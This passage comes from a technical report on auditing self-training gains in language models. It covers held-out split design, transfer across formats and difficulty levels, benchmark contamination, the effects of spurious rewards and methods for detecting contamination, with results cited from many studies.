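### Why a random split misses source-specific gain

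Suppose a pool consists of 100 templates with ten problems each, such as one word problem with ten different sets of names and numbers. The auditor removes a random tenth of the problems before training and tests the model on them afterwards. For each held-out problem, about eight of the other nine from its template stay in the pool on average, and the chance that none do is less than one in a billion. A model that has learned only one recipe per template will therefore do about as well on the held-out problems as on the pool. The auditor will correctly find no pool-specific gain, but can't tell how much of the model's improvement is source-specific. Holding out whole templates, topics or competitions fixes part of this problem.

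*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (Lin, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an ordinary split can miss. Its planning problems ask for the shortest time to finish a task when some steps can happen at once. For example, if boiling water takes 10 minutes, chopping vegetables takes 5, and cooking takes 15 once both are done, the answer is 25 minutes. Each problem can be written as text, as a graph (a list of which steps must precede which) or as Python code. The researchers trained models on 1,364 problems in one format, then tested them on 225 held-out problems in all three. Their training methods included reinforcement learning with an answer key and ten rounds of STaR.

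The models did much better on held-out problems in the format they had trained on, but the gains often collapsed in the other two formats. Models trained with reinforcement learning scored highest in the trained format but lost much of their lead in the others. After training only on graphs, Qwen2.5-1.5B tended to answer text problems by adding up all the durations, which would give 30 minutes in the cooking example.

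A test in another format can also understate what a model has learned. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning on text problems, the 1.5B model scored 53.8% on the text test. It scored 69.8% after 80 steps on text, and 78.2% after 40 steps on graphs followed by 40 on text. The graph problems had evidently taught the model something useful for text problems, but it needed practice with text to use it. An auditor who finds no transfer to a new format could therefore give the trained and untrained models the same short training in that format and compare them again.

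Rewording the questions is an easier test of the same kind. When Lin and colleagues rewrote the text problems in African American Vernacular English, the score of the model trained for 80 steps on text fell from 69.8% to 50.7%. The score of GPT-4o, which had no special training on the task, fell only from 78.2% to 72.4%. GPT-4o is a much stronger model, though, so the comparison doesn't show that the training caused the larger drop.

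### When the test questions are the pool

Some loops train the model on the test questions, without the answers, as *TTRL* does. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov, 2026) calls this *transductive* training, and calls training on separate prompts *inductive*. *SERPO* (2026), which applies training without answers to open-ended tasks, also distinguishes the adaptation set used for training from a separate evaluation set.

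A transductive score measures how well a model answers particular questions after practising on them, which is what someone with a batch of unanswered questions wants to know. But the score is a G_pool, even when it is reported under the name of a well-known benchmark. It is still a G_pool if the model never sees the answers during practice, because the model can learn to settle on one answer per question, which raises its score on the questions where that answer is right.

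Gkountouras and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 83 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) and tested it on those problems and three other benchmarks. In their method, a copy of the model reads a solution that reached the majority answer, and the model learns to predict what that copy would write.

| Training on the 83 AMC problems | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
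| None | 66.0% | 32.5% | 30.1% | 43.9% |
| Reward for matching the majority | 70.3% | 36.7% | 31.3% | 45.0% |
| Learning from a majority solution | 76.5% | 39.5% | 32.6% | 48.9% |
| Reward for the true answer, 60 steps | 71.7% | 38.4% | 31.8% | 45.4% |
| Reward for the true answer, 180 steps | 79.6% | 39.7% | 30.4% | 47.6% |

Between steps 60 and 180, training on the true answers added 7.9 points on the AMC pool and an average of 0.7 points on the other three tests. By step 180, the model had gained 13.6 points on the AMC pool and 3.7 on the other tests. Training on majority solutions gained less on the pool (10.5 points) but more on the other tests (4.8), so ranking the two methods by AMC gains alone would reverse their order on the other tests. That order could easily change, because the difference is small and each year's AIME has only 30 problems. Without fresh AMC problems, we also can't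 tell how much of the gap between AMC gains and gains on the other tests is specific to the pool and how much is specific to AMC problems in general.

A method that works when a model trains on a small set of test questions may fail when it trains on a large separate pool. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) describes majority-vote training of Qwen3-1.7B on 40 AMC problems. Training stayed stable and also raised accuracy on AIME 2024. When the model trained on about 17,000 separate problems instead, accuracy rose and then fell.

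### From easy puzzles to hard ones

Harder problems of the same kind show whether a model has learned a method that still works when there is more to do. Qi and colleagues included this test in their experiment with Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which each islander either always lies or always tells the truth. Two islanders allow 4 combinations of liars and truth-tellers, and eight allow 256. The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B on the same two- and three-islander puzzles in every round and tested it on 800 puzzles with two to eight islanders.

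| Islanders | Untrained | One round | Three rounds | One round with true solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 (as in training) | 62.0% | 70.9% | 75.2% | 78.4% |
| 4–5 | 31.0% | 45.4% | 49.6% | 52.6% |
| 6–8 | 10.3% | 17.5% | 19.7% | 21.4% |
| All | 31.0% | 40.7% | 44.1% | 46.6% |

The bottom row weights the seven puzzle sizes equally, so of the 13.1 points gained over three rounds, the two trained sizes contributed 3.8, the 4–5 group 5.3 and the 6–8 group 4.0. About 70% of the average gain came from sizes that were not in the pool, which is good evidence against simple overfitting to the training puzzles.

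The later rounds helped the hardest puzzles least. The first round added 8.9 points on the trained sizes and 7.2 on puzzles with six to eight islanders. The next two rounds together added 4.3 and 2.2 points, and the 2.2-point gain is no larger than the variation Qi and colleagues report for these scores.

Self-training on the model's own verdicts did not transfer noticeably worse than training on true solutions. Three rounds of self-training gained 13.2 points on the trained sizes, 80% of the 16.4 points gained by training on true solutions. On the hardest puzzles, self-training gained 9.4 points, 85% of the 11.1 gained with true solutions. This comparison favors self-training because the model trained on true solutions had only one round. When the researchers used true solutions for the third round, after two rounds of self-training, average accuracy reached 52.6% instead of 44.1%.

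In their conference slides, Qi and colleagues conclude that self-training doesn't improve generalization outside the training distribution. If larger puzzles count as outside it, their results contradict this, since accuracy on the hardest group nearly doubled. They also conclude that the gains come from confidence and not from new abilities, which is more plausible because pass@32 over all sizes rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%.

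Greater reliability alone can produce large gains on harder problems. Suppose training raises a solver's accuracy on each step from 80% to 90%. Its accuracy on two-step problems rises from 64% to 81%, and on five-step problems from 33% to 59%. The longer problems improve more, even though the solver has learned no new method. Easy-to-hard transfer is therefore evidence that a skill isn't tied to the training puzzles, but it is weak evidence of a new skill.

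The result most favourable to self-training came from the larger Gemma 3 12B. In this version of the loop, the model criticizes and revises its own solution for up to four rounds. When it rejects one version and accepts the next, it trains to prefer the accepted version. One round of this training raised average accuracy from 47.5% to 52.8%, compared with 53.6% for training on true solutions. The run on true solutions apparently used no revision, so the close scores may partly reflect revision as well as the quality of the model's verdicts. The method also uses much more computation and depends on the model's size, since it did not improve the 1B model.

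The 12B model improved by 7.1 points on puzzles of the sizes it was trained on and 6.8 points on puzzles with four or five islanders, but only 3.1 points on the hardest puzzles, which had six to eight. Training on true solutions did no better on the hardest group, adding 2.6 points. A method can therefore match training on true solutions on average and still transfer poorly to hard problems.

### Measure difficulty with models

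Easy-to-hard tests need a measure of difficulty, and human judgement is a poor one. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, instead used the public test results of thousands of language models to rate every question in six benchmarks. They assumed that

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

and chose the ability of each model and the difficulty of each question to fit the results. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is two units higher has an 88% chance. The ratings often disagreed with human measures. The number of reasoning steps in a problem had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty on GSM8K, but −0.08 on MATH.

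Kordi and colleagues split each benchmark into ten groups by difficulty, finetuned models on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine. Models improved most on the groups closest in difficulty to the one they had trained on. They improved less on more distant groups, and were sometimes less accurate than before finetuning. These losses occurred on both easier and harder problems than those used for training, so a model that trains on hard problems should also be tested on easy ones, which benchmarks like AIME barely contain.

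This was supervised finetuning on given answers, which may transfer less well than self-training. The puzzle experiment's results are more favourable, although its three size groups are much coarser than ten levels. The number of islanders is still a sound measure of difficulty, since the untrained model's accuracy falls steadily as islanders are added.

### Other benchmarks, and the Absolute Zero retest

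Qi and colleagues report results for the puzzle-trained models only on puzzles, so we don't know whether those gains carry over to other tasks. The gains mentioned earlier, 1.6 points on MATH-500 and 2.9 on TabMWP, come from a separate model trained on general reasoning prompts. That training also added 1.4 points on the hardest MATH problems, but MATH-500 draws on the same collection, so this is hardly separate evidence. The general training added 2.2 points on the island puzzles, compared with 9.7 from one round of training on the puzzles themselves.

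The difference suggests that self-training works best when the test resembles the pool. But many of the general prompts ask for proofs or scientific explanations that no program can check, and the model may have judged its own answers to these badly. Qi and colleagues say they cannot separate this effect from that of the mismatch between the prompts and the tests.

They also compared their results with the released *Absolute Zero* models, which had trained on programming tasks they wrote themselves.

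| Model | MATH-500 | Hardest MATH problems | TabMWP | Island puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.5% | 49.7% | 91.9% | 18.1% |
| The same after one round of self-training | 76.0% | 51.5% | 92.3% | 17.6% |
| *Absolute Zero*, from Qwen2.5-7B | 74.4% | 32.8% | 68.8% | 5.1% |
| *Absolute Zero*, from Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 72.6% | 40.1% | 78.5% | 8.5% |

Qi and colleagues warn that the comparison in this table is not fully controlled. Their own loop started from the Instruct model, which had already learned to follow instructions, while the *Absolute Zero* models started from raw ones. The table has no scores for those raw models, so it can't show whether self-play damaged reasoning outside the famous benchmark. The 5.1% on island puzzles could be a loss, a gain from an even lower start, or the result of trouble with the answer format.

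Even the MATH-500 column mixes two ways of testing. Its scores for the *Absolute Zero* models come from their original paper, where the Instruct model scored 76.4%, but its score for the Instruct model is the 73.5% that Qi and colleagues measured. The first *Absolute Zero* model, at 74.4%, is therefore 0.9 points ahead of the Instruct model in the table and 2.0 points behind it in the original paper. In that paper, the model scored 9.6 points higher after training than raw Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 64.8%.

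*Absolute Zero* sensibly treats predicting the inputs and outputs of programs as familiar, because the model practised these tasks, and writing code and solving maths problems as new. For the model that started from Qwen2.5-7B, the average over six maths benchmarks rose from 27.5% to 38.4%, and the coding average rose from 52.0% to 55.2%. The maths gain can't be source-specific in the usual sense, because the pool contained no maths benchmark problems. However, the Instruct version of the same model already scores 37.0% on those benchmarks, so much of the gain could come from general habits that ordinary instruction training also teaches.

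### Harder, recombined and new kinds of problem

Problems can be unfamiliar in ways that have little to do with difficulty. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) built *OMEGA*, a maths benchmark that separates three of these ways. A program generates the problems and their answers from 40 templates. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems per setting and always graded it against the true answers, so bad self-grading can't explain any failures.

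Harder problems used the same template at a higher level, for instance counting rectangles in a twelve-sided figure instead of an eight-sided one. Training on levels 1 and 2 added 61 points on logic-grid puzzles at those levels and 53 points on harder ones. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. On greatest common divisors, accuracy at level 3 rose only from 6% to 10%, and accuracy at level 5 stayed at 3% even when the model trained on levels 1 to 4.

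Recombined problems needed two skills that the model had practised only separately. In one setting, training raised accuracy on a polygon task from 13% by nearly 70 points, but accuracy on most combined problems rose by about 6 points or less. A model that had practised finding common divisors of whole numbers and roots of polynomials got no better at problems that combined the two.

The new kinds of problem looked like the training problems but needed a different method. For example, a model might learn to count five-letter words case by case, then be tested on words of length n, where it needs to count everything and subtract the invalid cases. Accuracy on such problems mostly stayed near zero. It rose by 10 points in one setting, but only on simple variants where the old method still worked. On matrix rank, training raised accuracy by 56 points on familiar problems but lowered it by 30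 points, from 70%, on the new kind, so a random split would have shown a large improvement and missed the drop.

These are results for one family of small models with short, narrow training, so they don't set a limit on what larger models can learn. Other experiments on recombination have also gone better, and the difference seems to depend on what the pool contains:

- Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, where a player combines given numbers to reach a target (3 × 7 + 5 = 26). After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers and expressions with unfamiliar structures, though they remained weak on some deeply nested ones. Every problem in this game already requires combining steps.
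- In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4B model that trained on chains of two problems solved 69.4% of three-problem chains, compared with 40.3% for one that trained on the original single problems.
- *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning extended two-part problems to between three and five parts, but only if the model had first seen some two-part examples. Without them it made no progress, although it had all the separate skills.
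- *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds a one-way effect, in which training on combined tasks also improves the single skills but training on single skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

*Select and Improve* notes that earlier work got models to combine skills without such examples, so the question isn't settled. An auditor should at least check whether the pool contains combined problems before treating success on them as evidence of recombination. If it does, longer chains test whether the model can solve harder problems, not whether it can combine skills in a new way.

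### Problems the model cannot have seen

All these tests require problems that are new to the model. Kordi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee this for public benchmarks, and that to be certain, they would need tests collected after the data cutoffs of all the models involved. In self-training, the relevant cutoff is the latest in the whole loop, which includes the training prompts and any separate model that writes questions or grades answers.

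A program can generate new island puzzles or *OMEGA* problems on demand, which avoids the wait. RandomCalculation, a set of generated arithmetic problems discussed in the next section, serves the same purpose. The numbers will be new even if the template is well known.

To test transfer, held-out problems must be new and also differ from the training pool in content or format. Next year's AIME will be unseen, but a model trained on past AIMEs will have seen problems in the same style.

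### Match the held-out set to the claim

In most cases, evaluators can choose what to hold out by listing the features that all the prompts in the pool share and crossing out any that the claim is explicitly limited to. For each remaining feature, they can then test the model on problems that lack it.

| Wording of the claim | Held-out set it needs |
|---|---|
| "Answers these questions better" | The same questions, graded against true answers |
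| "Is better at this kind of problem" | New templates or topics, at the same difficulty |
| "Generalizes from easy to hard" | Several harder levels, reported separately, and some easier ones |
| "Combines what it has learned" | Combined problems, with none in the pool |
| "Is better at maths" | Benchmarks from at least two other sources, one of them in another format |
| "Reasons better" | All of the above that apply, plus tests of other abilities |

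If the model's training data are unknown, the problems in every row except the first should also be newer than the data or newly generated. Testing claims of better behaviour requires held-out alignment benchmarks, which a later section covers.

In the Knights and Knaves experiment, all the training prompts are island puzzles with two or three inhabitants, written as text. The claim "Gemma 3 4B improved at island puzzles" covers puzzles with any number of inhabitants, so it has to be tested on larger ones, and the results there support it. Testing the broader claim "Gemma 3 4B improved at logical reasoning" would also require logic problems without liars and truth-tellers, and no scores on such problems are reported for the puzzle-trained models.

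## Check the training data for benchmark problems

Most published results use benchmarks that have been online for years, so the auditor needs to find out whether the model has trained on their problems or on close equivalents. This can happen in three ways:

- Benchmark problems can be in the pretraining data, the mass of mostly web text on which developers first train a model. The model then knows some of the answers before self-training begins.
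- Exact copies can be in the prompt pool. The benchmark score is then partly a G_pool, even if the paper reports it as a held-out result.
- Semantic duplicates can be in either place. Their wording differs from the test problem's, but a model that learns to solve the duplicate can also solve the test problem.

Pretraining contamination can inflate the measured gain from self-training, even though the model saw the same pretraining text before both tests. Subtracting the score before self-training from the score after it cancels out the contamination only if both versions of the model retrieve memorized answers equally often. Suppose a model has memorized the answers to 200 of 500 problems but retrieves only half of them because the prompt format is unfamiliar. If self-training gets the model used to the format and it then retrieves 95%, its score rises by 90 problems, or 18 percentage points,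 although it hasn't learned to solve anything new.

### Test whether the model can finish the question

An auditor can look for memorized problems without seeing the training data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models only the first part of each benchmark problem and counted how often a model reproduced the rest word for word, and how often its continuation contained the correct answer. Qwen2.5-7B, given the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", correctly wrote out the rest of a MATH-500 problem about powers of 2, then solved it.

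The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama3.1-8B after the first 60% of each problem:

| Benchmark | Qwen completes the problem exactly | Llama completes the problem exactly | Qwen answers correctly from 60% | Qwen answers correctly from the whole problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% | 53.6% | 72.2% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% | 43.4% | 53.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
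| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 2.0% | 7.0% |

The two AIME rows are the most convincing because the competition and style are the same and only the year differs. Qwen solved 4 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems whether it saw the whole problem or just the first 40%. On AIME 2025, which came out after the model, it solved 5 problems when it saw the whole problem and none when it saw only 60%.

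The last few words of a maths problem are often easy to guess, so the test produces false alarms when the model is shown too much of the problem. Given the first 80% of the text, Llama completed 10% of the AIME 2025 problems exactly, although it can't have seen them. The auditor should therefore show the model at most 60% of each problem, and run the same test on a newer benchmark and on another family of models.

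A low completion rate also doesn't show that a model wasn't trained on the benchmark problems. Wu and colleagues found that the base model of Qwen3-14B completed 43.6% of the MATH-500 problems exactly, while the assistant trained from it completed only 7.4%. The assistant may have memorized just as many problems but learned to respond to text instead of continuing it. It is better to test the base model, if the developer has released it.

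### Why random rewards can raise benchmark scores

Wu and colleagues were trying to explain the result that led Baroian and Berger to discard their Qwen2.5 experiments. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were correct. Randomly assigned rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. Spurious rewards often produced no gain for Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models.

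Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards, which contain no information about which answers are right, to a side effect of the training method. The method limits how far one update can change the probability of each token. With a typical limit of 20%, a token that starts at a probability of 0.5 has a band from 0.4 to 0.6. If random updates carry it past either edge, the method blocks updates that would push it further out and allows those that pull it back. A token that starts at 0.85 has a band from 0.68 to 1.02. Because no probability can exceed 1, this token can never pass the upper edge, so the limit can only correct it upward, when it falls below 0.68. Over many updates, tokens to which the model already gave a high probability become more likely.

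Both groups accept that training with spurious rewards has the side effect of strengthening what Qwen already favoured, but they disagree mainly about what that was. Shao and colleagues point to Qwen's habit of reasoning in computer code without running the code, which appeared in 65% of answers before this training and in over 90% afterwards. Wu and colleagues think the training strengthens memorized answers instead.

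Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject both accounts. According to the survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026), they argue that the side effect is too small to matter and that random rewards also help some models outside the Qwen family. They propose that random rewards do less damage to a strong model because it gives fewer wrong answers that could earn a reward by chance. They also argue that their training problems were clean, since none of the datasets appear among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources. But a model trained on clean problems may still have memorized the test problems. The list of sources isn't strong evidence either, given that Qwen could complete 42% of the AMC problems.

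### RandomCalculation

If Qwen benefits from random rewards because it is good at maths, the rewards should also work on problems it can't have seen. To test this, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that combines whole numbers up to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into random expressions. The resulting benchmark, RandomCalculation, has 1,000 problems at each length from 1 to 20 steps. One of the five-step problems is

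45² − (94/6) ÷ ((76/4) ÷ (19/5) − 35³) + 81²

which comes to about 8586.0004. Models rarely get all the decimals right, so the researchers gave partial credit:

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(error, 1) − 0.5 × min(relative error, 1)

An answer of 8586.4 would earn about 0.8 and an answer of 8600 about 0.5.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and tested it on the other 300, then did the same with ten-step problems. With correct rewards, the average reward rose steadily and eventually passed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement. Rewarding wrong answers and penalizing right ones quickly ruined performance. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct also needed correct rewards to improve, though it never passed the best of 16 attempts by its untrained version.

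Wu and colleagues conclude that the MATH-500 gains come from contamination rather than mathematical strength. Their experiment is good evidence that random rewards don't teach this model arithmetic, but MATH-500 and RandomCalculation differ in more than their age. Shao and colleagues' explanation also predicts little gain on RandomCalculation, because writing code without running it may help to set up a competition problem but won't help much with multiplying large numbers. The model also gave consistently high probabilities to the numbers in its MATH-500 answers, but often around 0.5 on the ten-step RandomCalculation problems. Strengthening what the model already favours would therefore help more on MATH-500, whether its confidence came from memory or from skill.

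*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also finds that, after training with spurious rewards, the model retrieves memorized solutions through a circuit that starts in layers 18 to 20. Strengthening or weakening parts of this circuit raised or lowered the performance that came from contamination. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the gains from random rewards largely disappear on AIME 2025, as one would expect if they depended on memorized problems.

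### The role of the chat template

Part of the gain comes from the way the researchers posed the questions. A chat template is a set of markers that presents a prompt as one turn of a conversation. Assistants train with these markers, but base models like Qwen2.5-Math-7B mostly don't. Wu and colleagues measured what the template does to an untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500:

| Part of the problem shown | Without template | With template | Relative drop |
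|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 72.2% | 50.6% | 30% |
| First 60% | 53.6% | 20.2% | 62% |

Removing the template adds 21.6 points, almost exactly what Shao and colleagues gained from random rewards. Much of the apparent learning may therefore be the model recovering from an awkward prompt, and Wu and colleagues interpret it this way too. The second row shows the model's ability to answer from an incomplete question, which depends heavily on memory. The template reduced this ability about twice as much, in relative terms, as it reduced ordinary accuracy. This suggests that training that gets the model used to the template would also make memorized answers easier to retrieve, as in the invented example above.

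Shao and colleagues found a similar effect themselves. Their follow-up post to *Spurious Rewards*, titled *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, describes an irrelevant prompt that raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training.

The February 2026 revision of their paper is the closest thing to a reply to the contamination argument. Its abstract attributes the gains to the side effect of limited updates and doesn't mention contamination. But it concedes that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen models "that do not reflect genuine capability improvements", and it advises researchers to test their methods on several families of models. Both sides agree on this, and it is the important point for an auditor.

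### Gains from random rewards on new problems

Memorized answers can't explain every gain from random rewards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained saved versions of OLMo-2-7B from different stages of its development and tested them on newly generated word problems in the style of GSM8K. The version from the end of pretraining started at 2.5% accuracy and gained an average of 79.5 points from correct rewards, but 4.3 from random ones. The developers then switched to a smaller set of high-quality, task-focused data. A version from early in this stage gained an average of 26.8 points from random rewards.

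The eight runs behind this average varied widely. Four of them rose from 13.5% to between 59.0% and 77.5%, and these four account for the gain. Across twelve versions from the same stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points for only three. A single run with random rewards can therefore overstate or understate their effect.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer in a certain place. Accuracy on real problems still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The model can't have learned arithmetic from random tokens, so it probably got better at following the instruction, using skills it already had.

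The new problems rule out memorized answers, but the model's task-focused training data may have included the same kinds of problem. In that case the model would have memorized a method, which a search for exact copies wouldn't detect.

### Semantic duplicates

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for such equivalents in Olmo 3's training data, all of which is public. The researchers searched the complete finetuning data and a random 1% of the pretraining data. They used a separate model to turn every text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. For each benchmark problem, they took up to 100 of the closest matches in each dataset and had a language model judge whether these were semantic duplicates of the problem.

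They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks, and for 75.9% of the problems in a test set from CodeForces, a competitive programming site. The CodeForces figure drops to 28.4% if only the closest match to each problem is counted.

Spiesberger and colleagues call these figures lower bounds because they searched only part of the pretraining data and their judge missed some duplicates that human reviewers recognized. However, false matches could inflate the figures, and they become more likely as a problem has more candidates. If the judge wrongly accepted 1% of unrelated pairs, a problem with 100 unrelated candidates would have a 63% chance of at least one false match. In a manual check, the judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of unrelated pairs, and the researchers had a stronger model review the accepted pairs to reduce such errors. The CodeForces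 figure depends on how well this second review worked. The MBPP figure is more reliable, since about 40% of the sampled close matches were duplicates.

The MBPP result also leaves unclear what should count as contamination. One MBPP task is to flatten a nested list, and almost any collection of Python code will include a solution. A model that learned this from ordinary code has learned some programming, which would be odd to call cheating. But its MBPP score is then weak evidence of how it would handle a task it had never seen.

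Standard filters miss nearly all of these duplicates because they look for shared strings of text. The table shows what share of the duplicate pairs each filter removed:

| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Shared string of 50 characters (GPT-4) | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| Shared sequence of 13 words (GPT-3) | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Olmo 3's own procedure | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's procedure | 0.8% | 0.04% |
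| All tested filters together | 10.9% | 0.6% |

The search also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set, a collection of logic-grid puzzles, in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. The developers had reported results on this benchmark and have since fixed the error. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, and Spiesberger and colleagues think that training on the test puzzles probably caused this rise. That is plausible, but only a second run without the copies could confirm it. The score had already risen by 10.4 points in the preceding training stage, where the researchers found no copies, so the model was also improving at these puzzles without them.

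### How much duplicates raise scores

To measure the effect of duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues finetuned Olmo 3 on copies of half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. For instance, they made semantic duplicates of MuSR's murder mysteries by writing a new story around the same clues and solution. They also tested the model on a control benchmark, which was meant to measure a similar ability with problems from another source.

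| Benchmark | Type of copy | Before | Copied half, after | Other half, after | Control benchmark, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3%, 27.7% |
| MuSR | New story, same logic | 66.0% | 85.8% | 86.2% | 28.3%, 29.3% |
| MBPP | Exact | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3%, 49.2% |
| MBPP | Reworded, with new code | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3%, 67.0% |
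| ZebraLogic | Exact | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1%, 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic | Reworded | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1%, 49.3% |

On MuSR, the model improved as much on mysteries without a copy in the training data as on those with one. Training on the most similar texts that were not duplicates had little effect on MuSR scores, so a shared topic is not enough to produce the gain. Spiesberger and colleagues use the term *shallow generalization* for a gain that extends to the rest of a benchmark but not to related benchmarks. This report calls it a source-specific gain.

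The control benchmarks are too weak to establish that the gains were source-specific. On TrueDetective, the control for MuSR, Olmo 3 scored 28%, while random guessing scores about 24%. The test is far too hard for the model, which could get better at murder mysteries and still fail it. ARC-Challenge, the control for ZebraLogic, consists of science questions, not logic puzzles. The most suitable control was HumanEval, which is a set of Python tasks like MBPP. Training on the reworded MBPP problems raised the HumanEval score by 11.7 points, so at least part of the gain transferred. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses and recommend controls on which the model scores well above chance.

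The researchers also tested whether duplicates matter when they are as rare as in real training data. For MBPP, they had found that about 40% of the 0.1% of texts closest to a given problem were duplicates of it, or about 4 in every 10,000 texts (0.4 × 0.001). They trained models on 10,000 examples that included four semantic duplicates of each of 125 MuSR mysteries, and compared them with models trained on a set that contained none. After ten passes, the models trained with duplicates scored higher on the other 125 mysteries, by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3-8B and 11.4 for Qwen3.5-9B.

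These gains may overstate the effect in practice. The duplication rate comes from MBPP, whereas Olmo 3's real data seem to contain no duplicates of MuSR. The rate is also realistic only for each mystery separately, because duplicating 125 mysteries at once made MuSR-style stories 5% of the training set. Some of Olmo 3's advantage also came from the comparison model getting worse. Its accuracy on the other mysteries fell from 57.4% after five passes to 51.0% after ten. The model trained with duplicates finished about 5 points above the comparison model's five-pass score.

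A model that writes its own training prompts could produce semantic duplicates of benchmark problems even if the initial prompts contain none. A model that can recite half of MATH-500 may well write similar problems when asked for new ones. An auditor should therefore search the prompts from every round, not only the initial ones.

### Detect contamination from reinforcement learning

When the prompt pool is secret, an auditor can try to infer from a model's behaviour which problems were in it. Older detectors look for text that the model gives an unusually high probability. They work poorly after reinforcement learning because it rewards correct answers and doesn't train the model to reproduce a given text.

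Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, look for a different sign. Reinforcement learning tends to narrow a model's answers to one line of reasoning, and they expect this to be strongest on problems from the pool. Their method, Self-Critique, has three steps:

1. The model solves the problem, always choosing its most likely next token. The auditor records its uncertainty at each token, measured as entropy (−Σ p log p over the possible next tokens).
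2. The model reads its own solution and tries to solve the problem in a different way. The auditor records the uncertainty again.
3. The auditor calculates how similar the two sequences of uncertainty values are and multiplies the result by the ratio of the shorter length to the longer one. For example, a similarity of 0.9 between answers of 400 and 500 tokens gives a score of 0.72.

A high score means that the model stuck to its original line of reasoning, which suggests that it had trained on the problem.

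Tao and colleagues tested Self-Critique by training models on some problems from a set and holding back the rest. They report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen training problem gets a higher score than a randomly chosen held-back one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the maximum is 1. Self-Critique averaged 0.70 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.64 on DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, while three detectors based on probability averaged between 0.42 and 0.53. On a smaller Qwen model, its AUC was about 0.60 for each of three reinforcement learning methods. Self-Critique also worked better on problems with fewer signs of pretraining contamination, so it is probably least reliable for old, famous benchmarks.

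LaRA (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) examines the model's internal activity instead of its answers. It compares a problem with several similar ones and blanks out key information in all of them. If the model trained on the original problem, removing this information should change its internal activity more for that problem than for the similar ones, and rewording the blanked problem should change it less. LaRA combines these measurements across all layers and compares them with values for problems known to be new. It requires the model's weights, so auditors can't use it on a model available only through an online service.

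The researchers tested both methods on three published models with known training data:

| Model | LaRA, AUC | Self-Critique, AUC | LaRA, share of training problems found at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMR | 0.80 | 0.44 | 46% |
| Eurus | 0.63 | 0.70 | 19% |
| Olmo 3.1 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 4% |

Neither method was reliable on all three models, and Self-Critique did worse than guessing on two of them. The test was also small and may have been too easy. Gwak and colleagues compared 30 of each model's training problems with a single set of 30 AIME 2026 problems, so a detector could score well just by recognizing AIME problems.

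Even the best of these results is too weak for judging individual problems. Suppose 50 of a benchmark's 500 problems were in the prompt pool. At LaRA's accuracy on LIMR, the auditor would flag 23 of the 50, plus about 22 of the 450 clean problems, so about half of the flagged problems would be clean. At its accuracy on Olmo 3.1, only 2 of about 24 flagged problems would have been in the pool. These detectors are more useful for comparing a whole benchmark with similar problems released too late for the model to have trained on them.

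### If the training data are open

1. List all the text that the model learned from, including the pretraining data, the finetuning data, the prompt pool and any prompts that a model wrote during the loop.
2. Search for shared word sequences, starting with the prompt pool. It is small enough to search completely, and this step would have caught the ZebraLogic error.
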